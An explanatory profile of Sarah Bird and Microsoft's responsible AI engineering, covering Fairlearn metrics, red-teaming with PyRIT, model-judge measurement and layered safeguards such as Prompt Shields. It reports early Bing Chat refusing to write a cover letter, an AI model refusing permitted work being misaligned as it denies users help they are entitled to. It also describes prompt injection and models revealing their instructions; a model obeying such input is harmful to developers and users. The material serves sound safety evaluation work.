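# Sarah Bird and responsible AI engineering at Microsoft

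## Who Sarah Bird is and how Fairlearn measures unfairness

Sarah Bird is a computer scientist and the chief product officer of Responsible AI at Microsoft. "Responsible AI" is Microsoft's name for making AI systems fair, safe, secure, private and accountable, and Bird runs the engineering side of that work. Her team looks for new risks in Microsoft's AI products and builds tests for them and controls to reduce them. The products include GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, the Copilot assistant, and Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023. All of them run on language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to an input. Before any of these products came out, Bird led the product development of Fairlearn, a free toolkit for checking whether a model treats groups of people unequally. A small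 table of numbers can hold the full results of a Fairlearn check, but not those of a chatbot evaluation.

Bird started in hardware, working on processor design for the Xbox 360 at 19, according to Mukherjee (2026) in *‘Evaluation is one of the most important tools’*, a write-up of a podcast with her. She earned her doctorate in computer science at Berkeley and joined Microsoft in 2013, while still a student. At Microsoft Research she was one of the founding researchers of FATE, a New York group that studies fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Between 2017 and 2019 she spent a year and a half at Facebook as a founding member of its AI ethics group. (Microsoft's *Sarah Bird* profile puts Facebook before Microsoft, which is true only of her second period there.) By 2019, according to her speaker biography for O'Reilly, the technical publisher, she was back at Microsoft,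 leading the development of responsible AI tools in Azure Machine Learning, the company's cloud service for building models. By August 2023, when CTech interviewed her for *Bird’s eye view*, 85 people worked under her.

CTech dates the start of FATE to 2016, and Mukherjee dates it to 2017. Microsoft Research's *FATE* (2017) page is dated 20 March 2017, but several of the group's members were writing together before then. Data & Society's *Sarah Bird* page lists an October 2016 paper by Bird, Hanna Wallach, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and Fernando Diaz on the ethics of AI systems that run experiments on their users. Most likely, the members came together in 2016 and the group had a public name by early 2017.

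### Who does what

The Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, sets policy, mainly through the company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. The second version, which Microsoft (2022) released publicly, requires a product team to complete an impact assessment and get it approved before development starts. If the system meets the definition of a "sensitive use", the team must report it to the office and accept any extra requirements from the review. If such a system misses its release criteria for human oversight, the team must work out a plan with the office to manage the gap.

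Researchers such as Wallach and Miroslav Dudík, both members of FATE, study what a harm is and how to measure it. Bird's engineers build the tests and safeguards that product teams use. These roles overlap. For instance, Bird contributed to the Standard, and Wallach helped write the paper that introduced Fairlearn.

Bird told CTech that the first version of the Standard, from 2019, was "not very actionable". Teams read that they should make a system fair and found little on how. Much of the current version follows a pattern that Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* also recommends to customers:

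1. Identify: list the harms a system could cause and rank them by frequency and severity. Part of this is the work of a red team, people who try to make the system misbehave so that its faults can be fixed.
2. Measure: feed the system many inputs likely to produce each harm, and count how often the harm appears and how bad it is.
3. Mitigate: reduce the harm, then repeat the measurement to see whether the fix worked.

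After that comes a plan for operating the system once it is public.

For fairness, the Standard requires a team whose product might serve some groups worse than others to name those groups, including groups defined by a combination of factors. For each metric, the team must write down any minimum performance it wants for every group and the largest gap between groups that it will accept. It must also tell customers about gaps that may remain.

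### Three kinds of unfairness

Fairness, in Bird's account to CTech, breaks down into three goals, and teams have to test for each one differently.

Quality of service is whether a product works equally well for everyone. Bird's example was Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial software for classifying gender from photographs made errors at a higher rate for women with darker skin than for men with lighter skin. Microsoft's own speech-to-text software also worked less well for some people. In the post that presented the Standard, Microsoft (2022) said that it had to learn how to collect data from communities respectfully, and that bringing in experts early had helped a great deal.

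Allocation is about who gets the loan or the job interview, and accuracy alone is not enough to make it fair. Bird pointed out that a credit model can predict repayment correctly from its data and still direct far more credit to one group than another, reinforcing an existing imbalance.

Representation is about how a system's output portrays people. *Fairlearn*, the 2020 paper by Bird, Dudík and colleagues that introduced the toolkit, gives an example from machine translation. The pronoun in the Turkish sentence "O bir hemşire" has no gender, and a system that translates the sentence as "She is a nurse" reinforces a stereotype.

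### How Fairlearn works

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. Before choosing a metric, the developer asks who the model might hurt and how. The worked example in Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions* follows this order, identifying the group at risk, then the type of harm, then the metric. The order matters because different harms call for different metrics. The developer would look at the approval rate if the concern is that one group gets fewer loans, and at an error rate if the concern is that the bank turns away people who would have repaid.

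Next the developer computes the chosen metric for each group separately. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the project's maintainers, describes MetricFrame, the component that does this. MetricFrame takes each person's true outcome, the model's prediction, and a "sensitive feature" such as sex or age, then calculates the metric for each group defined by that feature. The model doesn't have to use the sensitive feature as an input; the developer needs it only for the check.

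Then comes the comparison between groups. For approvals the usual measure is the demographic parity difference, which Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* guide defines as the highest selection rate of any group minus the lowest:

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[h(X) \mid A=a] \;-\; \min_a \mathbb{E}[h(X) \mid A=a]$$

Here *h(X)* is the decision (1 for approved, 0 for rejected) and *A* is the group. If the bank approved 620 of 1,000 men and 540 of 1,000 women, the approval rates would be 62% and 54%, and the demographic parity difference would be 8 percentage points.

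Getting that number to zero does not make the model fair in every sense. Suppose the bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, so the approval rates match. In group A, 800 applicants would repay, and the bank approves 560 of them along with 40 of the 200 who would default. In group B, only 500 would repay, and the bank approves 450 of them along with 150 of the 500 who would default. An applicant who would repay has a 30% chance of rejection in group A but only 10% in group B. The bank also lends to 20% of the future defaulters in group A and 30% of those in group B, and a default can wreck a borrower's credit record.

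The stricter standard that catches this is equalized odds. It holds when people who would repay get approved at the same rate in every group, and people who would default also get approved at the same rate in every group. One might hope to satisfy both standards at once, but usually that is impossible. Write *p* for the share of a group that would repay, *t* for the share of repayers the bank approves and *f* for the share of defaulters it approves. The group's approval rate is then

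$$p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the gap in approval rates is (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(*t* − *f*). The gap is zero only if the groups repay at equal rates or if the model approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which would make the model useless. So someone has to choose which kind of equality matters for the decision, and Fairlearn leaves that to its users.

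If the gap is too large, the developer can apply a mitigation. Bird and colleagues described two families of them in 2020.

One family of methods retrains the model under a fairness constraint that the developer picks, such as a limit on the gap in error rates between groups. The algorithm gives some training records more weight and others less, retrains the model, checks the result and adjusts the weights again. After 10 to 20 rounds, the model meets the constraint while giving up as little performance as possible. The authors call it surprising, at first glance, that re-weighting is enough, but there is a mathematical proof behind it. The finished model does not need anyone's sex or race as input when it makes a decision.

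The other family of methods adjusts the decision threshold without changing the model. A credit model typically produces a probability of default, and the bank rejects everyone above some threshold. Fairlearn can search for a separate threshold for each group so that the chosen metric is equal across groups. The model doesn't need retraining, but the bank has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. By 2023 the library also had methods that alter the input data before training.

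The last step is to weigh fairness against accuracy. Retraining produces a series of models, some fairer and some more accurate. The developer can plot each one with performance on one axis and disparity on the other, and a person then chooses among them.

### The loan study

The best-documented early trial of Fairlearn is a joint study by Microsoft and the accounting firm EY. In *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit*, Dudík, Chen and colleagues (2020) used data from more than 300,000 loan applications, about 8% of which had ended in default. They trained a standard model on 70% of the data, without sex as an input, and tested it on the rest.

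They assumed that a loan to someone who defaults costs the lender 11.5 times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. Since there were about 11.5 times as many repayers as defaulters, they could score the lender's cost as a plain average of the two error rates. They measured fairness with the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between men and women on the two error rates.

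| Model | Would have repaid, but rejected (women / men) | Defaulted, but approved (women / men) | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% / 35% | 37% / 31% | 8 points |
| Separate thresholds | 31% / 31% | 34% / 35% | 1 point |
| Retrained | 32% / 33% | 32% / 33% | 1 point |

The original model rejected creditworthy men more often than creditworthy women, and it approved women who later defaulted more often than men who later defaulted, even though its inputs did not include sex. Removing the sex column does not prevent such disparities when other columns, such as marital status, carry some of the same information.

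Both mitigations cut the disparity from 8 points to 1, while the averaged error rate stayed at 0.32, with no statistically significant change. Reducing the disparity to 4 points by moving a single shared threshold raised the averaged error rate to 0.40.

This is a good result, but a narrower one than the headline suggests. The remaining gap is 1 point, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. The table shows that the gap closed mostly because the retrained model rejects more creditworthy women, 32% compared with 27% for the original. The rejection rate for creditworthy men fell by only 2 points. Women also get fewer loans that they will default on, which Dudík and colleagues count as a benefit because default harms the borrower too. Whether women are better off overall depends on how one weighs a refused loan against a ruined credit score. The study treats the two as equally bad,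 which the researchers list as a limitation.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act adds a further problem, because it forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race and several other characteristics. A lender with separate thresholds would look up each applicant's sex and apply a different threshold to men and women, which Dudík and colleagues say is illegal under the Act. (There is a narrow exception for some thresholds based on age.) The retrained model doesn't look up an applicant's sex, but its training did use sex, and they warn that this too might be legally problematic. Legal scholars were still debating the question.

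Outsiders cannot rerun the study because the loan data are not public. Fairlearn's public version of the study uses 30,000 credit card records from Taiwan, with an artificial feature added to create a disparity between men and women. People can use it to teach the method, but not to confirm the finding.

Bird and colleagues acknowledged the toolkit's limits, writing that "it is not possible to fully “debias” a system or to guarantee fairness", because the causes of unfairness lie partly in society and partly in choices developers make long before anyone computes a metric. Weerts and colleagues add that it may sometimes be best not to deploy the system at all.

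### Whose project it is

Biographies of Bird differ on her role in Fairlearn. The machine learning podcast TWIML calls her a co-founder on its *Sarah Bird* page. According to Fairlearn's *About Us* page, Dudík started the project in 2018 as a small package to accompany a research paper on the retraining method. Contributors from Azure Machine Learning and Microsoft Research greatly expanded it in the second half of 2019. The 2020 paper names Dudík as technical lead, and Microsoft credits Bird with leading product development. Those two descriptions are broadly compatible, since the researchers supplied the mathematics and Bird helped turn it into a usable product.

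Turning the package into a product also changed its purpose. When Dudík, Wallach and their collaborators took it to practitioners, they found that few needed to repair a yes-or-no classifier. Practitioners commonly needed a way to find out whether they had a problem at all, so assessment became a central part of the toolkit.

Fairlearn left Microsoft's control in 2021, when it adopted neutral governance, and Bird is not among its nine current maintainers. The project is still active, and release 0.14.0 came out on 7 June 2026, according to the *fairlearn* page on piwheels, an index of Python packages. Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* notes list mostly maintenance changes, such as support for a newer version of Python.

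### Where per-group accuracy runs out

Fairlearn was built to address harms in allocation and quality of service. Bird and colleagues said in 2020 that it could not mitigate stereotyping or denigration, except where those result from the other two harms. In 2023, Bird told CTech that representation is the kind of fairness that matters for generative AI.

The difficulty comes from MetricFrame's inputs. It needs a true outcome for every record, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. A request for a short story about a nurse has no correct answer, so there is no error rate to compute. MetricFrame also needs a group label for each record, but the people a chatbot harms may not be its users. If a chatbot demeans an ethnic group equally often whoever is asking, splitting the records by user will show no disparity, even though the replies are still harmful.

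Quality of service still matters for a chatbot, which may handle one dialect worse than another. But even there, somebody has to decide what a good answer is before anyone can measure it. For demeaning text, somebody has to write down what a demeaning reply looks like, and then a person or a machine has to read and score the replies, as Microsoft did for Bing Chat.

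## Finding and measuring harms before release

When Microsoft gets a new AI model, many of its teams want to start building with it at once. Bird said in *How Microsoft is democratizing safe AI*, an interview on the podcast Pioneers of AI, that the AI red team gets it first so that work on tests and safeguards starts no later than work on products. She called bringing in the responsible AI team only at the end the "anti-pattern".

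But Microsoft ships thousands of AI features a year, and Bird does not have experts working alongside every team. A team adding a feature that follows a known pattern does the required testing and puts in the safeguards itself. Bird's group may see the feature only at the release review, which checks that the team did the right things and missed nothing.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. The company's central red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, so most features cannot have had their own red-team operation. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to the OECD, the company uses this team for its highest-risk models and systems.

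### What a red team can find

A traditional security red team looks for ways to break into a system. Microsoft's AI red team also checks whether a system produces stereotypes or leaks sensitive data and, more recently, whether it helps people make chemical or biological weapons. Bird says the job requires no particular background, only a talent for breaking AI systems. She says she is horrible at it and gets only "rainbows and kittens" when she talks to a system.

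Microsoft's red team uses a tool called PyRIT to automate the repetitive part of its work. PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts, and Microsoft released it as an open toolkit in February 2024. A red teamer supplies some starting prompts and a language model writes more. PyRIT sends these to the system being tested, scores the replies and can base its next prompt on the score. In one exercise on a Copilot system, the team generated several thousand prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft says people still have to probe by hand to find blind spots.

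A red team produces examples of harmful behavior. If a tester gets a chatbot to reveal private data, the engineers know that it can happen and have something to fix. They cannot infer how often it will happen to customers, because the tester chose inputs that seemed likely to work.

Automation makes it tempting to turn such examples into a rate. In April 2025 Microsoft built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its platform for customers who develop AI applications. As Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) explains, the automated scans there report an "attack success rate", the share of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that such rates often cannot support the comparisons people draw from them. (They work at Microsoft too, and Wallach is one of them.)

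One reason is that a language model can give different replies to the same input, so the rate depends on how many tries each attack gets. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from an earlier study, in which Meta's Llama 2 model had failed on 31% of them with one try each. When they sampled up to 50 replies per prompt, at a setting that makes replies more random, the failure rate was 83%. They used a different judge to decide what counted as a failure, but they did not use more sophisticated attacks.

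### How Microsoft measured Bing Chat

Testers can get a usable rate only if they fix the inputs, the number of tries and the scoring rule in advance. Wallach led the research on measuring harmful content in Bing Chat and described the method in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*, a 2023 podcast. Her team had already spent eight months building a way to measure fairness-related harms. For Bing Chat, they had to extend it to long conversations on any subject and to other harms, such as violent content.

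Wallach argued that a company can't skip measurement and go straight from finding a harm to fixing it.

Bird's team began by defining each harm, drawing on social science and linguistics. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, later illustrated this step with text that demeans a social group. Because "demeaning" is too vague to count, they look for specific patterns that researchers have linked to it, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease, and count how often each pattern appears. People who know nothing about machine learning can then criticize the list of patterns. A member of one of the groups might point out that it omits slurs, or calling disabled people "inspirational".

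The team then wrote inputs by filling in the blanks in sentence templates from word lists. A neutral example would be "Describe a typical working day for a [nationality] [occupation]." With 20 nationalities and 30 occupations, this template gives 600 inputs. The real templates were more pointed, and the team chose the words so that each input targeted a particular harm to one kind of group.

Then the team ran the inputs through the system, collected the conversations and scored them against written guidelines.

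Wallach's team examined existing benchmarks but decided to start from scratch. Many did not clearly define what they measured, and some lumped several harms together as "bias" or "toxicity". Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. Both relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

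The benchmarks also weren't specific to the product. Bing Chat may describe violence when it summarizes a film, but it must not threaten anyone. A user may talk about having been stereotyped, but the chatbot must not claim to have been stereotyped itself. Microsoft needed to repeat its measurements whenever it changed the system, so a one-off benchmark score was not enough.

Repeating them was expensive when people did the scoring. Microsoft's guideline for hate speech alone was a 20-page document for expert linguists. Bird told CTech in 2023 that her colleagues had turned it into a prompt that let GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, score conversations automatically. She called GPT-4's labels almost as good as a human's, and said that nobody on the team had dreamed of this a year earlier. Wallach was a little more guarded, saying that it took many rounds of revision before GPT-4 agreed with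 the experts to an acceptable degree. Neither gave a figure for how closely GPT-4's labels matched those of people.

### The 2023 framework

In October 2023, *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) described a general version of the method and gave some figures. Bird and Wallach are among its 17 authors. The framework uses language models for two jobs that people would otherwise do.

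1. One model plays the user. It gets a short role, for instance a man named John who has read about the Champions League schedule and wants to know more. Experts write the roles as templates, much as Wallach's team did.
2. The system under test answers, and the conversation goes on for several turns.
3. A second model acts as the judge. It gets the conversation, a definition of the harm and some scored examples, and it returns a score with a written reason.
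4. The software counts the conversations that break the rule and divides by the total. The result is the defect rate.

Suppose a team tests a chatbot for violent content with 200 conversations. The judge scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, and the team counts 7 or more as a defect. (The paper's example also counts a 7, though its formula, read literally, counts only scores above 7.) If 18 conversations score 7 or more, the defect rate is 18/200, or 9%. The team then adds a safeguard and repeats the test, and 6 conversations score 7 or more, a rate of 3%. If the safeguard had no effect, a drop that large would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times.

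The result depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose 40 conversations scored 5 or more before the change, and 38 did afterwards. With a threshold of 5, the rate would have gone from 20% to 19%, and the same safeguard would look nearly useless. It would have made the worst replies milder without making many of them harmless. Whether that is good enough is a policy question that Magooda and colleagues leave to the organization building the product.

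#### How well the judge agreed with people

The paper checks the judge on one measure, groundedness, meaning whether the source text given to the system supports its answer. People and GPT-4 scored the same 266 answers from 1 to 5. Their scores matched exactly for 60% of the answers, were within one point of each other for 80.5%, and were within two points for 93.6%.

For about one answer in five, the judge's score was at least two points away from the person's on a five-point scale. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would agree, which the researchers left for later work. The judge's instructions may explain some of the disagreement. Under them, an answer gets a 5 if it follows from the source and a 1 if the source contradicts it. An answer that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as one in which a chatbot has invented a plausible detail,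 can get any score from 1 to 5.

#### Comparing three models

Magooda and colleagues then compared three models, which they did not name. GPT-4 played the user and also acted as the judge. These are some of the defect rates:

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Hateful or unfair content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Sexual content | 1.37% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
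| Reproducing songs | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Reproducing books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Reproducing news | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Revealing its own instructions | 79.4% | 51.5% | 53% |

The paper gives no sample sizes, so the small differences mean very little. A team would need roughly 60,000 separate conversations per model to reliably detect a difference between 17.7% and 17.1%. But the gap on songs is large enough that even 50 tests per model would detect it.

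Magooda and colleagues suggest that Models 2 and 3 may be more suitable for products because they leak less protected material and reveal their instructions less often. The claim about leaks is reasonable for songs and news, but Model 1 leaks material from books at half the rate of the other two. Models 2 and 3 also have identical leak rates for songs, books and news, which the researchers take as a hint that their test set needs improving.

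### What a defect rate means

A team that sees no failures in 200 test conversations can be fairly confident that the true failure rate on similar inputs is below about 1.5%, but not that it is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 200 clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%.

This holds only for inputs like the ones in the test, not for a language, topic or trick that the testers left out. Multiplying the rate by a product's daily traffic wouldn't give an estimate of daily harm either, because the testers picked the inputs to provoke failures. Magooda and colleagues say their rates are relative, useful for comparing systems or versions but not for estimating absolute risk.

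#### Why the rate is not a lower bound

They also say that people should treat their rates of harmful content as a lower bound, because a model prone to producing some kind of harmful text may be bad at recognizing it, and because missing a harmful reply probably does more damage than flagging a harmless one. But which error does more damage has no bearing on which is more common. In the same passage, they report that the judge sometimes justified flagging a defect by citing text that was not in the conversation.

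Chouldechova and colleagues write out the arithmetic. Let *h* be the share of conversations that are really harmful, *t* the share of harmful ones that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. On average the measured rate is

$$t\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

This is lower than *h* only if the missed harms outnumber the false alarms. When harm is rare, nearly all conversations are harmless, so even a small *f* produces many false alarms.

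In the earlier example, the judge found 18 defects in 200 conversations, a rate of 9%. Perhaps only 10 of those 200 conversations were really harmful, and the judge caught 8 of them and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 190. The true rate would then be 5%.

False alarms can also distort comparisons, which is more serious because the framework is meant for making comparisons. Suppose the safeguard cuts the number of harmful conversations from 10 to 5, and the judge catches 4 of those. Suppose it also makes the replies blander, so the judge raises only 2 false alarms. The measured rate falls from 9% to 3%, a cut of two thirds, when the real cut was one half.

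Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail 50% of the time. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The measured failure rates are therefore 46% and 60%, which makes the second system look much worse even though both fail equally often.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit that used 6,442 human-checked samples, found this problem in practice. In tests with deliberate attacks, model judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and much of the apparent success of some popular attacks came from the judge's false alarms. These tests are harder for judges than ordinary use, so the result does not mean that every defect rate is worthless. But it does mean that evaluators can't assume a judge's mistakes all go in one direction.

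There is a partial remedy, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out. People score a separate set of conversations, the team compares those scores with the judge's to estimate *t* and *f*, and then it solves for the true rate:

$$h = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{t - f}$$

With the numbers above, *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 10/190, and the formula corrects the 9% to 5%. In practice, *t* and *f* are estimates. If the human-scored set has only 10 harmful conversations and the judge catches 8, the true *t* could be from about 44% to 97%. The margin of error on the final figure has to include that uncertainty. Teams also need to re-estimate *t* and *f* for each system they compare, because the judge's errors can differ between systems.

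#### Scores that change from run to run

Magooda and colleagues found that the same judge could score the same conversation differently on different runs. They had it score each conversation several times, for example five or seven, and kept the majority result. This multiplies the computation needed for judging by the same number. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) still found low consistency across runs, with some ratings close to arbitrary.

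Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes a judge's answer more stable, but it makes the answer more accurate only if the judge is usually right. If the judge is right on 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time and a majority of seven 97%. But if some type of conversation misleads the judge, so that it is right on only 40% of runs, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time.

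### Does the judge follow the guidelines?

The approach assumes that the judge applies the guidelines it receives. This matters a lot for Microsoft, which rejected the public benchmarks because it needed rules specific to its products.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, changed their verdicts when their safety policy changed. One revised policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the policy changes should have altered more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges altered only about 5%. Removing the policy made almost no difference to their accuracy.

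The judges did understand the rules. When the researchers kept the rules but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges followed policy changes more than twice as well. Most also had no trouble applying an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Apparently the word "safe" triggers the idea of safety a judge learned in training, which overrides the written policy.

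This casts doubt on whether agreement with human experts shows that a model is following its guidelines. If GPT-4 scored conversations much as Microsoft's linguists did, it may have been following their 20 pages of guidelines, or it might have given similar scores without them. Alloula and colleagues did not test the Bing Chat guidelines, so their study can't show which is true. A team can test its own judge by changing a rule and checking whether the scores change accordingly.

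It is also unclear which answer a judge should agree with, because two careful people can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is condescending. Most validation studies make each rater pick one answer and then combine the answers into a single "correct" label. The 2025 paper *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compared this method, on 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, with letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. Judges chosen with the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the alternative.

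Wallach has moved in the same direction since Bing Chat. In 2025 she and her colleagues called agreement with labeled data "a single, very narrow definition of validity". They want teams to also check, for example, whether a measure of demeaning text is only picking up negative text, and whether its results confirm what is already known, such as that demeaning replies are a common source of user complaints.

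A check against complaints requires real users. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji, Wallach and colleagues, 2025) compares AI evaluation with medicine, where some side effects appear only after a drug is on sale and the reports then improve the next round of trials. The paper cites the 2023 framework as one of several newer approaches that go beyond fixed benchmarks, but says that large gaps remain. Bird had made much the same point to CTech about Bing Chat, saying that her team had worked on it for a long time but "it was not fully tested until it reached the users".

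## Reducing harms in layers and correcting products after release

Microsoft uses more than one safeguard because no test finds every fault. Wallach told Microsoft Research that most products now combine several, in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. How well this works depends on whether the safeguards all miss the same things.

### What each layer does

The first layer is training on human preferences, which the company that develops the model usually does. The model produces two replies to the same input, a person picks the better one, and further training makes replies of that kind more likely. After many such choices, the model produces less abuse on many subjects, including ones for which nobody wrote a rule. But the training only makes abuse less likely, and it isn't specific to a product, since a bank's chatbot and a children's tutor may start from the same model.

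The system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the model receives with each user's input, adds the product's own rules. In Wallach's example, the developer tells a chatbot to be informative and not to perpetuate stereotypes. Developers can rewrite these instructions without retraining the model, but the model may not follow them. Some users of the early Bing Chat got around its instructions through prompt injection, which is input that leads a model to depart from its developer's instructions. In her March 2024 Microsoft post, *Announcing new tools in Azure AI*, Bird wrote that even small changes to the prompt can significantly affect quality and safety.

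A content filter is a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those above a set severity. Because it is separate, it can stop a harmful reply even when the model fails to follow its instructions. Wallach said that filtering was long the main way to reduce harm, yet companies are seldom open about how they do it. Filters for offensive content don't catch politely worded falsehoods, such as a wrong voting deadline, because they aren't hateful, sexual or violent.

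The interface can help people catch false statements by citing sources, warning that the AI may be wrong, or letting them edit a draft before they use it. These measures depend on people checking the output, and a citation can make a false claim look well supported.

Monitoring looks for patterns over time, such as one user who keeps sending harmful requests. Azure's monitoring shows developers how much the filters and blocklists have blocked, and it uses the same flags to look for abusive users. It will therefore probably also miss harms that the filters miss.

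Finally, a company can delay a product or decide not to release it, which prevents its benefits as well as its harms. Bird gave Pioneers of AI the example of Microsoft's facial recognition software, which used to guess people's gender and emotions. The company retired those features because a smile doesn't show that someone is happy. Bird acknowledged that blind people could benefit from even an imperfect version, but Microsoft judged that the unsuitable uses outweighed the suitable ones.

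### How the layers add up

Suppose a product receives 10,000 harmful requests and has three layers that each miss 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the first layer lets through 1,000 requests, the second 100 of those and the third 10. If all three miss the same requests, 1,000 get through, because the second and third layers catch nothing the first one missed.

Even a modest overlap does most of the damage. Suppose 5% of the harmful requests get past every layer, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the layers handles well. Each layer still misses 10% in total, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining requests. The share that gets through all three is

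$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501$$

That is about 501 requests, or 1 in 20, fifty times as many as if the misses were independent. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would stop at most one more, so the team would do better to find out what the other 500 have in common. The common factor could realistically be language, since Microsoft trained and tested Azure's main text filters on eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others.

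Adding layers also blocks more harmless requests. If each of the three layers blocks 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Out of a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, the three layers would stop 999 harmful requests and nearly 30,000 harmless ones, so about 97% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

Even without a filter, a model can decline requests that the rules allow, which is called over-refusal. According to CTech, the early Bing Chat refused to write a cover letter for a job application on the grounds that this would be unfair to other candidates. ChatGPT wrote one when asked.

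### The safeguards for Azure customers

Bird's team turned several of these layers into services that other companies can add to their applications. The most general is Azure AI Content Safety, which checks text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Public Preview* announced the first version, which rated the severity of each category as 0, 2, 4 or 6. The current documentation calls these levels safe, low, medium and high.

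The customer picks a threshold for each category. A threshold of medium flags medium and high content, and a threshold of low flags everything except "safe" content. (The documentation labels the low threshold "least restrictive", but by its own description that setting flags the most.)

The definitions show how hard it is to choose a threshold. A message from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and asks for advice counts as low-severity self-harm content, so a customer who picks the low threshold could block that message. Historical references to the Holocaust count as medium-severity violence even when they don't endorse it, so a school that blocks medium content might lose part of a history lesson. Microsoft suggests that customers who get too many false alarms review their thresholds or consider a custom policy.

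Prompt Shields protects the system prompt by checking for prompt injection before text reaches the model. It checks both the user's message and outside material that the model reads for the user, such as a website or an email. Microsoft released the check on user messages in November 2023 under another name, and Bird announced the check on outside material in March 2024. Davalos (2024), in *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff*, reported that both were going into Azure AI Studio, where developers build assistants that use their own data.

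Neither tool looks for ordinary factual errors. For those, Bird's March 2024 post introduced groundedness detection, which compares an answer with source documents that the developer supplies and marks the parts they don't support. Customers soon asked what they could do with a marked passage besides block it, since cutting a sentence can leave the rest incoherent. Microsoft's answer was a feature called correction, which a company blog post by katelynrothney (2024), *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, describes step by step. Here is how it would handle a shop's refund policy:

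1. The shop supplies a document that says "Customers can get a refund within 30 days of delivery."
2. A customer asks about refunds, and the chatbot drafts the answer "You have 60 days to get a refund."
3. The detector marks the sentence because it conflicts with the document.
4. The service sends a new request to the language model, which compares the sentence with the document and rewrites it. If the document had nothing on the subject, the service might delete the sentence instead.
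5. The customer sees "You have 30 days to get a refund" and never sees the first draft.

Now suppose the shop cut the refund period to 14 days last week and nobody updated the document. "30 days" still matches the source, so it passes the check, and a customer who asks for a refund on day 20 won't get one. Worse, if the chatbot had given the right answer, 14 days, the service would have changed it to 30.

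On its *Groundedness detection* page, which still lists correction as a preview, Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date. In one of the page's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate, and the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The corrected answer, "The interest rate is 4.5%", omits the date.

The feature has other limits. Microsoft supports it only for English. The Decoder pointed out that it makes answers more consistent with their sources but doesn't fix the model's tendency to invent things. The feature also uses AI to check AI. Bird told Kertscher (2024), in *Meet the Woman in Charge of Responsible AI at Microsoft*, that her team uses AI both to detect a system's mistakes and to correct them. If the checker misreads a document in the same way as the chatbot, it won't catch the mistake.

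### The launch of Bing Chat

When Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, none of these Azure services was on the market yet. Preparation had begun the previous summer, when a few people at Microsoft got early access to GPT-4 and Aether, its advisory committee on AI ethics, organized a rapid evaluation. The model was far more fluent than GPT-3 and reasoned better, but it had many of the same risks, some of them possibly worse. It stereotyped people, made things up and could write very persuasively. A couple of months later, Wallach learned that GPT-4 was going into Bing, and she said she felt "anxious but excited" about her part in the work.

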